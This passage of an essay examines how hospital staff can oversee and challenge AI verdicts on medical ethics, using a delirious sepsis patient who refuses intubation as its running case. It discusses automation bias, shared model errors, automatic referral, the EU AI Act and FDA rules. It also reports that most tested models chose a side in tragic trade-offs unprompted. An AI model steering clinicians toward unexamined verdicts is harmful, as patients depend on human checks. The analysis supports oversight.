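Neither part would be easy to apply to ethics. Hospitals have no accepted accuracy figure for ethical verdicts. The traffic light works only if other models don't make the same error, and in Mugu and colleagues' test of cases about patient autonomy, three LLMs agreed with one another more than with physicians. If all of them classified the man as a textbook competent adult, the light beside "Refusal valid" would be green. A nurse with doubts might then have to challenge a verdict shared by four machines.

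Hubbard and colleagues propose a stricter rule for tragic trade-offs, in which two moral values conflict. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, they want an AI to explain that such a case is morally ambiguous and give no recommendation. For the man who refused the tube, the AI might reply that he could die if the team respects his refusal, that forcing the tube on him could violate his rights, and that the team must decide.

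If the AI declined to choose a side in tragic trade-offs, clinicians would have no verdict to defer to. However, the AI would have to recognise the trade-off. The Center suggests that the models may follow a simple rule of putting human safety first, in which case they would not detect a tragic choice. Designers could instead have the AI withhold a verdict whenever it rates a case as hard, since the models did rate tragic trade-offs as hard. Most models that Chandak and colleagues tested chose one side even when nobody told them to, so developers would have to train or instruct them to stop.

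The rule also has a drawback for staff. A junior doctor who asks for help at night and learns only that the case is difficult has gained very little. The rule might not help the man either, because his team may get a fact wrong. An AI can correctly list autonomy and survival as the competing values and still assume that he had capacity. It would be more useful if it identified the fact on which the verdict depends and who could check it.

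### Giving someone the job of objecting

None of these measures helps a person who has a doubt pass it to someone who can act on it. In *'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023), Morgan, Hashem and colleagues point out that proposals for overseeing AI usually put a single decision-maker "in the loop", while hospitals oversee decisions through teams. Consultants routinely question juniors about the reasons for a plan, but juniors find it hard to question consultants. An AI's verdict may go unquestioned if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked it.

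A hospital could therefore name one member of each shift to argue against any AI judgement about life-sustaining treatment. Objecting would be that person's duty, so nobody could treat it as defiance, and the night nurse would know whom to tell if she disagreed. This would lower R, the trouble she expects for a mistaken objection.

The idea is plausible, but none of the experiments described so far tested it. Colleagues may discount an objection that they know someone has to make. They may also keep their own doubts to themselves because objecting is now another person's job, which would be another form of diffusion of responsibility. And the person assigned to object may have nothing useful to say. On the night in question, the nurse heard the confused remark, but she may not have been assigned that role.

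Automatic referral avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone's courage. The hospital would define the cases in advance, and software would alert an ethics consultant or a second senior doctor whenever one arose. A rule might cover every AI judgement against life-saving treatment for a patient with delirium. It would catch cases in which the AI had persuaded the whole team, which a system that relies on someone disagreeing would miss. Automatic referral would also help in hospitals like those in the Croatian survey, where most staff did not know whom to contact about an ethical dilemma.

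A rule for passing cases to a human needs a good trigger. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes software that handles routine triage and passes morally difficult cases to a human. In the version the researchers built, a case counted as difficult when two patients had the same score and only one bed was left. If one patient had scored 0.25 points higher, the software would have decided by itself, although a doctor might have found the choice just as hard. A trigger based on a diagnosis such as delirium is easier to check, but it works only if somebody has recorded the diagnosis.

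Referral also takes time that a man with failing lungs may not have. Ethicists rarely work at night, and if a rule refers too many cases, staff will start to treat the alert as paperwork. If 30 of every 100 verdicts were referred and three of those were wrong, the consultant would have to review an average of ten cases to find each error. That may be worthwhile for decisions about life support, but probably not for most others.

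Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, give a reason to discuss disagreements instead of declaring a winner. They object to asking whether the doctor or the AI has more authority, because medical decisions involve values as well as knowledge, and some disagreements prompt useful reflection. They also ask whether patients should be told about the disagreement. In the man's case, the disagreement would at least be a reason to speak to his daughter again. But somebody still has to decide before his breathing fails, so a hospital that invites discussion also needs a rule for when to end it.

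### An AI that shares the medic's values

Military researchers are instead trying to make the AI agree with the person who uses it. Langford, in the UK Defence Journal, reports on British and American trials of battlefield triage in October 2025. The researchers first assessed how participants balanced aims such as saving the most lives and protecting quality of life. An AI then acted as lead medic in a simulated disaster, with priorities that either matched the participant's or deliberately differed. Participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

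The researchers were still analysing the results when Langford wrote. Even if people are more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their values, that will not show that delegation is safe, because the AI may make the same mistakes they would.

Suppose that a medic and an AI each judge 20 of every 100 cases wrongly, and that the medic catches the AI's errors only in cases she would have judged correctly herself. If their errors are unrelated, they share about four, and she can catch the other 16. If matching the AI to the medic makes them share 14, she can catch only six. A matched AI would also remove much of the contrast that seemed to help Festor and colleagues' physicians recognise unsafe doses. Matching could still help overall if it made the AI wrong less often, but the trials would have to measure errors to show whether it does.

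In a hospital, the doctor's values are usually the wrong ones for an AI to match. The decision about the man with sepsis should depend on whether he would accept a tube when thinking clearly. An AI that shared his doctor's strong commitment to autonomy might accept his refusal too quickly, and the doctor would not find that odd.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

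These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date covers AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws, which include many medical devices.

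An ethics adviser might not fall into either group, and a general-purpose chatbot probably does not become a medical device just because a doctor asks it about a refusal. Even after 2028, Article 14 may therefore not cover the most common way ethical verdicts now reach a team.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians can fall outside this regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A recommendation that consists only of "Refusal valid. Do not intubate" gives them no basis to review.

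The FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support in January 2026. It now tolerates some software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. That condition makes sense for a drug dose but fits badly with contested ethical cases, where reasonable doctors see more than one acceptable option.

Professional guidance tends to establish who is responsible without explaining how to disagree with an AI. England's health service, for example, leaves the final decision with a healthcare professional. Lawton and colleagues want guidance to state that an AI is not a senior colleague to whom clinicians should defer, and to explain what clinicians should do when they disagree with it. They expect most disagreements to be about advice that is defensible but not the best, because AI tools seldom give obviously wrong advice. The entry about the man is an example of defensible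 advice that is not the best.

### A right that staff may not use

Article 14 and the laws that would protect staff who override an AI share an assumption, which is that people who are free to object will do so when they should. A wrong verdict goes unchallenged for two main reasons, however, and a right to override deals with only one of them:

P(challenge a wrong verdict) = P(notice that it is wrong) × P(object, having noticed)

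Suppose staff notice half of an AI's wrong verdicts and object to 60% of those, so they challenge 30% overall. If a new legal right leads them to object to 90% of the errors they notice, they challenge 45%, and most errors still go unchallenged. If the hospital instead changes the workflow so that staff notice 80% of the errors, they challenge 48%, even without the new right. With both changes, they challenge 72%.

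Different invented figures could easily favour the legal right, for example on a ward where nurses see the errors clearly but fear punishment. But the right cannot help someone who believes the AI. Most participants in the trolley experiment thought the advice had not changed their judgement.

Staff may also overestimate how readily they would use their right to ignore the AI. Lawton and colleagues cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% were confident they could ignore an AI's recommendation if they disagreed with it. In the mock consultations, doctors who did disagree said they second-guessed themselves and felt doubtful or bewildered. Some trauma staff in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment worried that ignoring the AI could make teammates distrust them. One surgical resident said a junior might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says". Another thought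 it would be hard but possible, since doctors already disagree with test results.

The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for is a weak remedy by itself. Training did not stop ChatGPT's errors from misleading physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. An overseer can know that people rely on machines too much and still not notice when she does it herself. The law would probably protect patients better if it required hospitals to test whether staff catch planted errors, as some of these experiments did, and to change the workflow if staff miss them.

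### The refused tube at three in the morning

The best-supported design for the man with sepsis has three parts: staff record their own assessment first, the AI's verdict stays hidden until then, and certain cases go automatically to a second person. The evidence comes mostly from diagnosis and emergency care, and nobody has tested the three parts together.

When the patient's breathing worsens, the doctor on call opens his record, which shows that he has refused a breathing tube, that nurses found him disoriented on three of the last five checks, and that his daughter says he would want the tube. The record gives no verdict on whether his refusal is valid. The software prompts the doctor to assess his capacity and the night nurse to add anything she has observed. The nurse writes that he mistook the ward for his old workplace. She can report this without contradicting anyone, because nobody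 has yet said that his refusal is valid.

The doctor asks the man what the tube is for and what will happen without it. Suppose he says he has to finish his shift. She records that he lacks capacity, and only then asks the AI, without telling it what she found. If it replies "Refusal valid", the software calls the consultant because the two assessments differ, so she does not need to decide whether to object. Her note gives the consultant a reason to doubt the AI's verdict. The hospital also needs to choose a default in advance, in case the man's breathing fails before the consultant answers. Intubation is the more cautious default when there is good evidence that he lacks capacity, because the team can remove a tube later but cannot reverse his death.

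Suppose instead that he answers clearly and says he understands that he may die. The doctor records that he has capacity, and the AI agrees. Delirium comes and goes, so both may have judged him on 15 lucid minutes, but he may also really mean it. A design that called the consultant only when the doctor and the AI disagreed would do nothing here. The automatic rule for patients with delirium still brings in the consultant, who can read the nurse's note, ask whether the man gave the same answer earlier, and talk to his daughter. If his answer has been consistent, the team should respect it and keep him comfortable.

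The design fails if the doctor has six other patients waiting and types "has capacity" without going to the patient's bedside. The AI's answer may then match an assessment that never took place. The consultant will still be called, but he will be told that the refusal is valid according to both the doctor and the AI, and he may go back to sleep unless the nurse is also on the call.
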